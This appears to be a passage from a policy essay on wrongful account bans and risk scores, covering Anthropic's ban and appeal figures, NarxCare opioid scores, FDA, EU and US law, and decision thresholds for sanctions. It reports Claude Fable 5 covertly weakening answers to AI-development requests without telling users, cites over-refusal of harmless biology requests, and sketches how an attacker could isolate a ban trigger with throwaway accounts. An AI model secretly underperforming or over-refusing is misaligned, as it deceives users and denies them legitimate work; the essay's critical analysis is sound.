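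Anthropic has published counts of bans and appeals for every half-year since July 2024. The percentages in this table follow from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
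| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting mistakes or more willing to forgive. A few large errors could also have raised the number. Anthropic suspended the Argentine company Belo in this period, but about 60 accounts are too few to noticeably affect a total of 42,000.

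The 10.6 percent covers only bans that were appealed, so it is neither the share of all bans that were wrong nor the false positive rate, which is the share of all harmless accounts that Anthropic banned. People who appeal are not a random sample, so the figures don't support applying the rate to all 11.4 million bans, which would imply about 1.1 million wrongful bans in six months. A spammer with a thousand throwaway accounts may not bother to appeal, while a developer who has lost their work probably will. But some innocent people also give up or move to a competitor.

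If every overturned ban was a mistake, at least roughly 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, or about one in 270. The true number could be much higher if reviewers fail to recognise mistaken bans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 10,000 bans, of which 1,000 are mistaken, and that 200 innocent and 200 guilty users appeal. Careful reviewers who recognise 160 of the innocent users, and restore nobody else, would overturn 40 percent of appeals. Worse reviewers who recognise only 20 of them, and also restore nobody else, would overturn 5 percent. The company made 1,000 mistakes in both cases, but the lower overturn rate makes its bans look more accurate.

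新智元 treats the low success rate of appeals as proof that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than let one offender go. It also assumes that most people who appealed were heavy users who relied on Claude for their work. Anthropic's totals can't establish either claim, because Anthropic doesn't break them down by cause, and some bans were for signing up from an unsupported country.

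The range of reasons for the bans may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement only in terms of violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If it began counting bans on those additional grounds at the same time, the earlier figures are not fully comparable with the later ones.

The latest figures date from July 23, 2026. If Anthropic keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish the next ones early in 2027, and the number of bans may well be higher. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that in August and September the company expanded its systems for finding and restricting violators. Paying customers who broke its rules had accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

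Other companies publish little comparable data. OpenAI's main transparency page counts government requests and child safety reports, but not bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI publishes separate data files for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that it counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figure is higher than the number of locked accounts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. Google doesn't appear to publish appeal figures for Antigravity.

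According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through online platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. That is nearly three times Anthropic's most recent reversal rate. But the European total includes decisions about individual posts, which reviewers can judge much more easily than a user's intentions over several months.

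### Getting access back

OpenAI promises to reverse its action if an appeal succeeds. It doesn't say alongside that promise whether it also deletes the flags that led to the ban. If the flags stay on the account, the user could return with a record that makes another ban more likely.

Companies have also restored many accounts at once. In February 2026, Google reinstated everyone it had restricted for using forbidden third-party tools with Antigravity, although an executive had first suggested that only "eligible" users would regain access. Google restored accounts whether or not their users had broken the rule, so the reinstatement doesn't show how many restrictions were mistaken. According to PiunikaWeb, Google kept the rule but named the forbidden tools and promised clear steps for getting an account back in future.

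Some people can't get their access back. A safety identifier is a code that marks one person's requests to OpenAI through another company's product, and OpenAI "cannot currently unblock" an identifier it has blocked. OpenAI uses these blocks when it is highly confident of a violation, which makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out.

The student on the homework app may have asked the suspicious questions about toxins for a school project. OpenAI lets businesses receive warnings and deactivation notices about identifiers, so the app's owner may learn of the block, but the student will learn of it only if the owner explains. OpenAI's appeal form asks for an OpenAI user ID and organisation ID, and the student may have neither.

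Even if the owner looks at the project and concludes that the student is innocent, OpenAI can't lift the block. The owner could give the student a new identifier, but OpenAI tells businesses to keep blocked users from opening new accounts, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. The owner would therefore be risking the service for everyone else. OpenAI's use of the word "currently" suggests that it may fix this. For now, blocking individual users protects others from collective punishment but is one of the hardest measures to reverse.

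### Why companies keep reasons secret

An explanation that helps an honest user correct a mistake may also help an attacker avoid the next flag. Anthropic has warned investors that some customers it cuts off may return through replacement accounts. Someone who does this could use the explanation for the first ban to make the second account last longer.

The secrecy protects less if an attacker can easily find the trigger without help. Suppose a company bans an attacker immediately after 64 messages, one of which was enough to cause the ban. The attacker could send half of the messages from a new account, see whether it is banned, and then repeat the test on whichever half contains the trigger. Six new accounts would be enough to identify the message. A gang that buys accounts in bulk can afford that, but an honest user would probably never try it and might break the rules by doing so.

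Testing the system works much less well for an attacker if the ban comes days later or depends on a pattern across many conversations. Revealing exactly how the score works would then tell the attacker things that a few tests could not. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify for the details of an account-level score than for those of a filter that blocks a single message immediately.

Patients are less able to exploit an explanation. A patient who learns that using a second pharmacy raises their score might avoid doing so, but they can't erase a prescription that a pharmacy has reported. Bamboo Health already publishes its inputs and default thresholds, so hiding an individual patient's score does little to prevent evasion.

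### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried withholding notice on a large scale when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that Fable 5 would limit its own effectiveness when it detected requests about developing advanced AI models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users would still get an answer, but no sign that it was deliberately weaker. By contrast, Anthropic showed users a notice when it restricted requests about hacking or biology.

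Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argued that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the case of people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, pointed out that medical researchers could be affected if their work on cancer or Alzheimer's involved AI.

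Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Flagged requests would visibly go to the older Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which had allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

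The technical argument for secrecy makes sense. If nobody knows that a filter exists, nobody rewords requests to get around it, so the company can look for a few specific signs. Once people start rewording, it has to look for vaguer signs, which appear in a larger number of harmless requests. Secrecy might therefore have reduced mistakes, and Anthropic warned that false positives could increase after the change.

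Mistaken restrictions are harder to find when they are hidden, and they can do more damage. Users can't report a restriction they don't know about, so Anthropic couldn't use complaints to check whether there really were "very few false positives". A researcher who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may build on it for weeks, or conclude that a good idea doesn't work, whereas an open refusal would let them switch to another tool. Once the practice became known, even users whom Anthropic had never flagged could suspect sabotage whenever Fable 5 gave a disappointing answer.

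Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic still downgrades some of these requests, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and the danger of helping foreign adversaries catch up with the United States. Anthropic now tells users about the limit, which at least allows them to argue with it.

### Explaining a ban without revealing the trigger

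A company could name the policy it thinks the user broke without fully explaining its decision. That might have been enough for the recruiter whom OpenAI banned for "cyber abuse" after they pasted in security specialists' résumés, because the connection between the résumés and the category is fairly easy to guess. It wasn't enough for the developer of the export tool, who knew the category but couldn't see what an ordinary business feature had to do with it.

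Users could find the cause of a flag more easily if the notice also said when the flagged activity took place. When Anthropic suspended the accounts of about 70 colleagues at the agricultural technology company, one employee began checking their own recent activity for a cause. A notice that named the policy and the week of the activity would have let the company check which projects were running at the time. The week could also reveal that an account had been hijacked, if its owner had been on holiday then. An attacker who tried one trick a day could learn from an exact date which trick had failed, but would learn much less from the week.

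The developer of the export tool asked for warnings to include the conversation or request, the section of the policy and a short description of the behaviour. These details would probably have settled the case in minutes, but they would also show an attacker what to reword. That risk may be acceptable for warnings about ordinary programming, where mistaken warnings are common and a single successful attack does limited damage, but not for warnings about biological weapons. An OpenAI representative called the suggestion useful feedback but gave no timetable.

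OpenAI already uses limited explanations for a related problem. When it detects that an AI agent may have done something its owner didn't intend, it can send the business an alert with a category, such as a possible unintended data transfer. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* specifies that the accompanying reason is a "customer-safe description" derived from the category. The alerts concern accidents by software, not misuse by people, but a similar list of standard reasons could work for bans. For example, a security tester banned for "repeated requests to test systems that appear to belong to someone else" would know to send proof of permission, but wouldn't learn which words or how many requests had triggered the ban.

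Bans for an unsupported location, an unfinished identity check or a shared account need even less secrecy. A company can state the full rule and tell the user what proof would resolve the problem without revealing its detection methods.

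## What the law requires and who can check the scores

US law requires very little explanation from AI companies or the makers of opioid risk scores, so they mostly choose how much to explain. European law gives banned users stronger rights, but it is unclear how many of those rights apply to chatbot conversations.

### How opioid scores came into use without review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat a disease. Many devices need its permission before they go on sale. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. According to guidance from the FDA (2026), exempt software has to meet four conditions:

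1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information about the patient.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, without directing the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The first opioid scores predate this exemption, and the FDA took years to explain how it would apply the conditions. According to its slides, the agency issued a first draft of the guidance in 2017, a revised draft in 2019 and the final version in September 2022. Meanwhile, Buonora and colleagues describe how money from state and federal justice departments helped NarxCare spread. Searches of the prescription databases, with or without scores, rose from 61.5 million in 2014 to 1.4 billion in 2023, according to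 American Medical Association figures in *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025), a Medscape article.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA wrote that software which gives a risk score for a specific disease or health condition fails the third condition. The agency cited automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it thought more likely when the software offers a single answer. Its examples of regulated devices included software that identifies possible opioid addiction from prescription patterns, family history and other data.

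That example resembles NarxCare, but NarxCare doesn't use family history, and its Overdose Risk Score concerns the risk of death rather than of an addiction diagnosis. Buonora and colleagues thought the FDA guidance supported treating NarxCare as a device. But the guidance is not binding, and the agency did not apply it to NarxCare.

### The petitions against NarxCare

In May 2023, the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit group, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded device, send Bamboo Health a warning letter and start a mandatory recall, according to the FDA's list of petitions. One of the two petitioners was Lynn Webster, who had created the Opioid Risk Tool.

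Bamboo Health replied that NarxCare was "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps clinicians decide. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist who has evaluated prescription databases, called this "splitting hairs" in Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). A lawyer quoted in the same article said that regulating NarxCare could bring the FDA into conflict with state laws, because states run the databases.

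The FDA did not rule on these arguments. On July 21, it rejected the petition because the request was "not within the scope" of the petition process, as Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. The agency does not use that process to decide whether to take enforcement action against a company, so the rejection doesn't show that the FDA considers NarxCare exempt or its scores safe.

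The Doctor Patient Forum, a group that represents people in pain, petitioned the FDA again in March 2025. It asked the agency to classify NarxCare as a medical device, write clear rules for risk-scoring software and make companies disclose their methods for independent review. The group may have asked for a classification instead of a recall to avoid the earlier objection. The petition had drawn more than 1,000 comments by May. The FDA's list shows no reply, but its newest entries date from the month the petition arrived.

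A coalition of companies and others interested in decision software asked the FDA to rescind its 2022 guidance, and another petitioner argued that the guidance violated doctors' freedom of speech. Senator Bill Cassidy accused the agency of expanding its authority without identifying a safety problem to justify it.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and moved towards the companies' position. It deleted the sentence about risk scores and dropped opioid addiction from its examples of regulated devices. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

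An official confirmed in the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that software can go unregulated even if its only output is a risk score. One example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours would still be regulated, because the doctor would not have time to check its reasoning.

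Whether NarxCare qualifies probably depends on the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that even companies with secret formulas describe their software's inputs, general method, underlying data and test results, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. In one of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because doctors can't see which factors influenced its advice.

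Bamboo Health can argue that it meets this standard, since it publishes the inputs and their approximate weights, and clinicians can read the prescriptions behind a score. But it reports a precision of about three in four, far higher than a doctor could expect among ordinary patients, few of whom die of an overdose. A doctor who applies that figure to ordinary patients will greatly overestimate the risk of those with high scores. The FDA has not said publicly how it would weigh this problem.

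The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, found that unusual for a revision of this size. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), they welcome much of the revision but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also point out that the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules and can reverse that choice.

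The FDA later asked for evidence about how exempt software affects patients' safety and set a deadline of August 13, 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. This lets patients report harm, but only after the software has reached them.

### Would regulation have helped?

Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that the FDA has the authority to regulate prescription database scores and should use it to find out whether the scores are safe and effective. After the article appeared, the final 2022 guidance strengthened its legal case, but the 2026 revision weakened it.

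Part of Oliva's argument holds under both versions. The exemption assumes that clinicians use their own judgement, but Oliva doubts that they freely choose to rely on these scores when the DEA can search the same data. Even a doctor who understands exactly how a score works may still be afraid to ignore it.

Review before sale might also have produced evidence sooner. Epic developed its opioid score in 2019, but the large outside test that showed how many patients it missed didn't appear until 2026. Buonora and colleagues want manufacturers to prove that such tools improve patient outcomes, and to give outsiders enough data to check the tools, before clinics adopt them.

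FDA approval would not solve every problem, though. The agency doesn't decide whom a doctor treats, so it could not have made Kathryn's gynaecologist keep her as a patient. Approval might also make a score harder to overrule, because a government-endorsed number looks more authoritative. And a score can rank patients well enough to satisfy a regulator even if most of its flags are wrong.

A single national review would also have to account for local versions. Bamboo Health told Axios that four states had asked for extra information in NarxCare, such as a patient's earlier overdoses. The states are in a good position to check the scores because they sign the contracts. Buonora and colleagues suggest that states insist on outside validation first, or at least display a warning beside any score that the FDA has not approved.

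### The rights that come with a credit score

KFF Health News observes that a Narx Score can limit a prescription much as a credit score influences the terms of a loan. But the person being scored has far more rights when the score is for credit. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must say so, name the agency that supplied the report, and disclose the score it used and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The agency normally has to investigate within 30 days, and it must correct or delete anything it can't verify. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal.

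If Kathryn had had the same rights, her gynaecologist's office would have had to give her the score and a short list of factors, perhaps "number of prescribers" and "overlapping prescriptions". She could have worked out much sooner that her dogs' medicines might be the cause. If the agency investigated and kept the entries because they were technically accurate, she could have added a brief statement to her file explaining that the drugs were for her dogs.

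Credit laws don't normally cover doctors' refusals to prescribe or bans from AI services. Similar protections also wouldn't guarantee that patients get their drugs. Lenders can still refuse a loan after explaining why, and a frightened doctor could still refuse to prescribe even after the patient's record had been fully corrected.

Credit law shows that people can get useful explanations even when scoring companies keep their models secret, because applicants still learn which facts counted against them. This approach works less well for AI accounts, since an attacker can reword a request much more easily than a borrower can fake years of repaid loans.

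### What the EU's Digital Services Act gives a banned user

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on how online services moderate content, includes many of the protections that flagged AI users lack. Three of its articles are the most relevant to these users.

| Article | What a user gets | Which services it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A statement of reasons for a restriction, including a suspended account | Hosting services, which store information for users |
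| 20 | A free internal complaint system, open for at least six months after the decision | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public |
| 21 | Access to a certified outside body that can review the dispute | Online platforms |

The statement of reasons must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke and whether software played a part. It must be as specific as reasonably possible, which leaves a company some room to protect its detection methods, but a bare accusation of "cyber abuse" would be hard to defend. Platforms can't leave complaints to software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The outside body's ruling is not binding, and the user can still go to court.

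Another article, on people who frequently post plainly illegal material, addresses the problem of accumulating flags. Before suspending someone, a platform must consider how many illegal items they posted, what share of their activity these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. The same approach would protect a heavy AI user who had ten false flags among 10,000 harmless requests. It would protect a security specialist less, because a large share of their work looks suspicious.

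Whether AI users have these rights depends on which part of the service they used. A saved conversation arguably counts as information stored at the user's request, which would make that part of a chatbot a hosting service and entitle a banned user to an explanation for the ban. The rules for online platforms probably don't apply to private conversations, because these aren't shared with the public. Those rules are more likely to cover features for publishing work or sharing it with everyone.

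Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the law and reports only on those. It mentions action against accounts among its measures for the covered services, but its overview doesn't list the covered features. Someone banned over a private conversation therefore can't tell from the overview whether Anthropic believes it owes them a statement of reasons.

Small companies are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules, and people outside the EU can't rely on them.

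### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law offers another route, whether or not a chatbot is a platform. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but a company that relies on this exception must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would make the contract exception easier to use.

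A company might avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person approve the result. The EU's highest court limited this approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the score was calculated, but SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and called the details a trade secret.

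SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the agency would say it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked.

Bamboo Health defends NarxCare much as SCHUFA defended its own score, by saying that the company calculates the score and the clinician decides. A patient who complains to either may be sent to the other. NarxCare is an American product, so the judgment doesn't help its patients. If a company offered a similar score in Europe, a court following the same reasoning would look at how clinicians use it in practice. It would give less weight to warnings in a manual if most clinicians refused patients who scored above a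 certain number.

AI companies usually calculate the score and decide on the ban themselves, so the main issue for them is whether a person really reviews the decision. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court ruled on a similar case, in which drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its staff did much more than accept the software's results. Article 22 would probably still apply to an AI company if its reviewer spent only a few seconds approving a ban.

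The effect on the user also has to be significant, which almost certainly includes a report to the police but not a slower answer. A ban is less clear, though someone who loses a tool their business depends on has a stronger case than someone who used it for recipes. No leading judgment has settled this for AI accounts.

In a second credit case, decided in February 2025, the court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in terms that person can understand. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. An AI company could use the same arrangement if it fears that explaining a flag would help an attacker, since a judge can examine what triggered the flag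 without publishing it.

### What American users can rely on

In the United States, a banned user's rights depend mostly on a contract the company wrote. OpenAI's terms from December 2024, for example, allow it to close an account if it determines that the user broke its rules or that their use could cause risk or harm to anyone. The second ground can cover a user who broke no rule. Users can appeal, but most disputes that go further must be settled in arbitration instead of court.

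Even a user who won might recover little. The same terms limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is at most $240, which wouldn't cover many hours of a lawyer's time. Large business customers can negotiate better terms, such as a warning period, but individual developers usually can't.

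US consumer law forbids companies from deceiving their customers. If a company promised that a person would review every appeal but let software reject appeals instead, regulators could take action. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them.

The new state laws on advanced AI give wrongly flagged users no right to notice, reasons or an appeal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law requires developers to report a wave of mistaken bans. SB 53 also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, but it would not protect someone who revealed that the company was banning thousands of harmless people.

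The omission is understandable because these laws were written to prevent disasters, but it leaves companies with lopsided incentives. Missing an attacker could lead to an official report and a fine, while banning a harmless person leads at most to an unsuccessful appeal.

SB 53 offers one indirect way to hold companies accountable. It forbids them from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their published safety framework. A company that included a limit on mistaken bans in that framework could get into legal trouble for falsely claiming to have kept to it, but the law does not require such a limit.

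### Whether outside assessors could check wrongful flags

If users can't see the evidence against them, an independent reviewer could examine it for them. AI companies have recently given outside assessors access to their offices and systems, though mainly to examine the dangers of their models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

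OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced an assessment of wrongly flagged users. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to investigate this if they came across a problem, but OpenAI's assessors would presumably need it to be in their agreed scope. METR and OpenAI's assessors specialise in what models can do and how they behave. Judging whether a ban was fair takes other skills, including knowledge of the work that banned users say they were doing.

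The assessors would need a random sample of bans, because appeals leave out everyone who gave up. The sample could be fairly small. If they checked 1,000 bans and found that 10 percent were mistaken, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, even for a company that had banned 11.4 million accounts. But if only 1 percent of the bans concerned hacking or weapons, the sample would contain about ten such cases, far too few to estimate how often those bans were mistaken, so the assessors would have to sample each type of ban separately.

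For every account in the sample, assessors would need the messages that led to the flag and enough of the surrounding conversation to understand them. They would also need the monitor version and threshold in use when the account was flagged, what the human reviewer saw, how long the review took, and any evidence from an appeal. To find out how many dangerous users the system misses, they would have to read some unflagged accounts too. Ideally, two assessors would judge each case without knowing what the company had decided.

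Companies do not keep all of this evidence. According to Anthropic's privacy pages in 2025, the company could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety classifiers gave them for up to seven. If it keeps both for the maximum time, the score outlasts the conversation by five years, during which nobody could check whether the user deserved it. When a company has agreed not to retain a business customer's data, there may be no conversation to examine at all.

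Users may not want assessors to have more access, because another group of strangers would be reading their private conversations. Assessors could work inside the company's systems with names removed, but a diary or a description of someone's job can still identify them. Even with every record, assessors could not know for certain what a user intended. They could establish whether the evidence supported the company's accusation, which is more than any banned user can find out today.

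## Designing account-level systems that do less harm

The best way for an AI company to respond to a flagged account depends on how likely the user is to be dangerous, how much harm the response would prevent, and how badly it would hurt the user if the flag is wrong. A simple rule from decision theory combines all three.

### When a flag justifies action

Let p be the chance that a flagged user is dangerous, B the harm that an action would prevent if so, and C the cost to the user if not. On average, acting prevents p × B of harm and costs harmless users (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger than the cost when

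p > C ÷ (B + C)

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives a rule for any classifier whose two kinds of error are not equally harmful. If a missed case is r times as harmful as a false alarm, the classifier should flag a case only when the probability that it is real is above 1 ÷ (r + 1). Doctors can use the same rule. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so a patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20 percent.

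For an AI account, suppose B is 1,000, on an invented scale where slowing a harmless user's replies costs 1.

| Action | Cost to a harmless user (C) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Slower replies | 1 | 0.1% |
| Reduced capability | 50 | 4.8% |
| Ban | 500 | 33% |

In the earlier example with 100 million accounts, the very accurate system flagged about 111 harmless users for every attacker, so a flagged user had a 0.9 percent chance of being an attacker. That would justify slower replies, but neither of the other actions. Human review raised the chance to about 45 percent, which would justify a ban.

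*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies the same logic to software that screens for opioid misuse. It subtracts p ÷ (1 − p) of a correct flag for each mistaken one, where p is the threshold for action. Epic's score produced 185 correct flags and 2,480 mistaken ones. At a threshold of 5 percent, the mistaken flags cancel out about 131 correct ones, so acting on the score still does some good. At 10 percent, they would cancel out about 276, more than the score produced, so acting on it would do more harm than good.

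The table of AI sanctions is simplified in two ways. It gives every action the same B, although slower replies surely prevent less harm than a ban. If slower replies prevented only 10 units of harm, the threshold for using them would be 9 percent. The table also compares each action only with doing nothing. Suppose reduced capability would prevent 900 of the 1,000 units. A ban would then prevent only 100 more units and do 450 more units of harm to a harmless user, so the company should prefer the ban only if p is above 450 ÷ 550, or 82 percent.

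Companies may also underestimate C. A wrongful ban that costs the company a $20 subscription can put a developer out of business. If C is 5,000 for that developer, the threshold for a ban rises from 33 to 83 percent.

### When the possible harm is enormous

If B is one million, perhaps because the danger is a biological attack, the threshold for a ban falls to 0.05 percent. The company could then ban 2,000 people to stop one attacker. It could also ban all 101,000 flagged accounts in the earlier example without reading any conversations.

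The arithmetic is correct, but a million is probably too high a value for B. The rule should count only the harm the ban prevents beyond what blocking dangerous requests would prevent anyway. Suppose blocking already prevents 99 percent of the harm, and half of the banned attackers carry on with another company's model. B then falls to 5,000 and the threshold rises to about 9 percent, ten times the chance that a flagged user in the example is dangerous.

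Bans on social media have had mixed results. *The Great Ban* (2024) followed 17,000 Reddit users after the site closed many toxic communities. About 16 percent of them left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6 percent less toxic on average, but 5 percent of users became more than 70 percent more toxic than before. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), which reviews other such studies, concludes that bans can reduce harm but may also move it elsewhere. Someone planning a serious attack has a stronger reason to find another service than someone who insults strangers.

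The company can also review an account before banning it. If the review takes a day, an immediate ban prevents only the harm the user could do that day, and the company can switch off the dangerous capability during the review.

A good objection to this argument is that blocking requests won't stop an attacker who has found a way around the filter, so B may really be close to a million for that user. Clear evidence that someone has bypassed the filter on a catastrophic subject should therefore lead to a ban sooner than suspicious questions that the filter stopped.

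Very low thresholds also require very accurate probabilities. According to *To do or not to do* (2021), the rule works only with calibrated probabilities, not with scores that only rank people. Of 10,000 users whom a calibrated system rates at 0.05 percent, about five should turn out to be dangerous. If only one does, the company is banning people whose actual risk is far below its threshold, and it may never notice.

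The chosen threshold at least makes the company's priorities explicit. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating everyone with a 5 percent risk of a disease means regarding a missed case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. By the same logic, banning everyone with a 0.05 percent chance of being dangerous means regarding a missed attacker as about 2,000 times worse than a wrongful ban.

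### Block the request before penalising the person

When a system mistakenly blocks a request, a harmless user loses one answer, but a mistaken penalty on the account also affects everything else they do on the service. Blocking requests before penalizing accounts therefore limits the harm from most mistakes. It also gives the company more evidence, since a confused student will probably move on and an attacker may keep trying.

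*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) suggests that blocking can change behaviour too. The study covers 412 million Facebook comments by American adults. Facebook's software scored comments for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The researchers compared comments that scored just above and just below each threshold, a method that would also work for NarxCare's flags. Users whose comments were deleted broke the rules less often afterwards and gradually went back to commenting as much as before. Hiding comments had no significant effect.

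Facebook also sent users a warning when it deleted a comment, so the effects of the deletion and the warning can't be separated. Most of these users had probably lost their temper in an argument, so the result is more relevant to careless AI users than to determined attackers, who may respond to a block by rewording the request or splitting it up.

Stricter blocking also affects users who have never been flagged. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused 4.7 percent of harmless biology requests, up from 1 percent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to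 cybersecurity.

### Penalties that start small and expire

OpenAI already uses sanctions that range from extra checks to a ban. Meta, which owns Facebook, has the longest record of such a system. *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023) explains that the company now waits longer before imposing long penalties because nearly 80 percent of users with only a few strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days. Meta now usually starts restricting an account at the seventh violation, after several warnings and explanations. It still acts immediately on serious violations such as terrorism or child exploitation.

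Meta also had a security reason for the change. Its old penalties included 30-day blocks, during which it couldn't observe how a user behaved. The blocks made patterns of rule-breaking harder to spot and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. An AI company has a similar reason to prefer a restriction that leaves the account partly usable.

Since then, Meta has let people erase a first strike for most less serious violations by completing a short lesson about the rule. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025), more than 2.1 million Facebook users did so in three months. In a survey attached to the lesson, nearly half of the Facebook respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and more than 35 percent said Meta had misunderstood their post. An earlier Meta update, *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies*, reported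 that people who removed a strike this way became less likely to break the same policy again. But people willing to take a lesson might have behaved better anyway.

Longer penalties don't necessarily work better than short ones. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found that the length of a temporary block on Wikipedia did not appear to affect whether an editor misbehaved again. But editors were much less likely to misbehave again if a moderator later shortened their block. The study suggests that these editors came to see the system as fair. Another possible explanation is that moderators shortened the blocks of people who apologised convincingly.

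People can learn from a warning only if they know what it refers to. Some OpenAI users have received unexplained warnings, including one described in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, so these warnings are unlikely to work as well as Meta's explanations.

Letting flags expire protects heavy users. In the earlier example, a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of requests, so a harmless user who sent 10,000 requests had a 99.7 percent chance of getting three flags. If the company reset the count after every 1,000 requests, the chance of ever reaching three would fall to about 57 percent. Resetting it after every 100 requests would lower the chance to about 1.5 percent.

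A patient attacker can exploit expiry by spreading requests out and waiting for old flags to disappear. A company could let borderline flags expire quickly and keep confirmed serious ones for longer. Expiry also does little for the security specialist in the earlier example, who would still have an 88 percent chance of reaching three flags within any 100 requests.

### Reviewers who don't just approve the score

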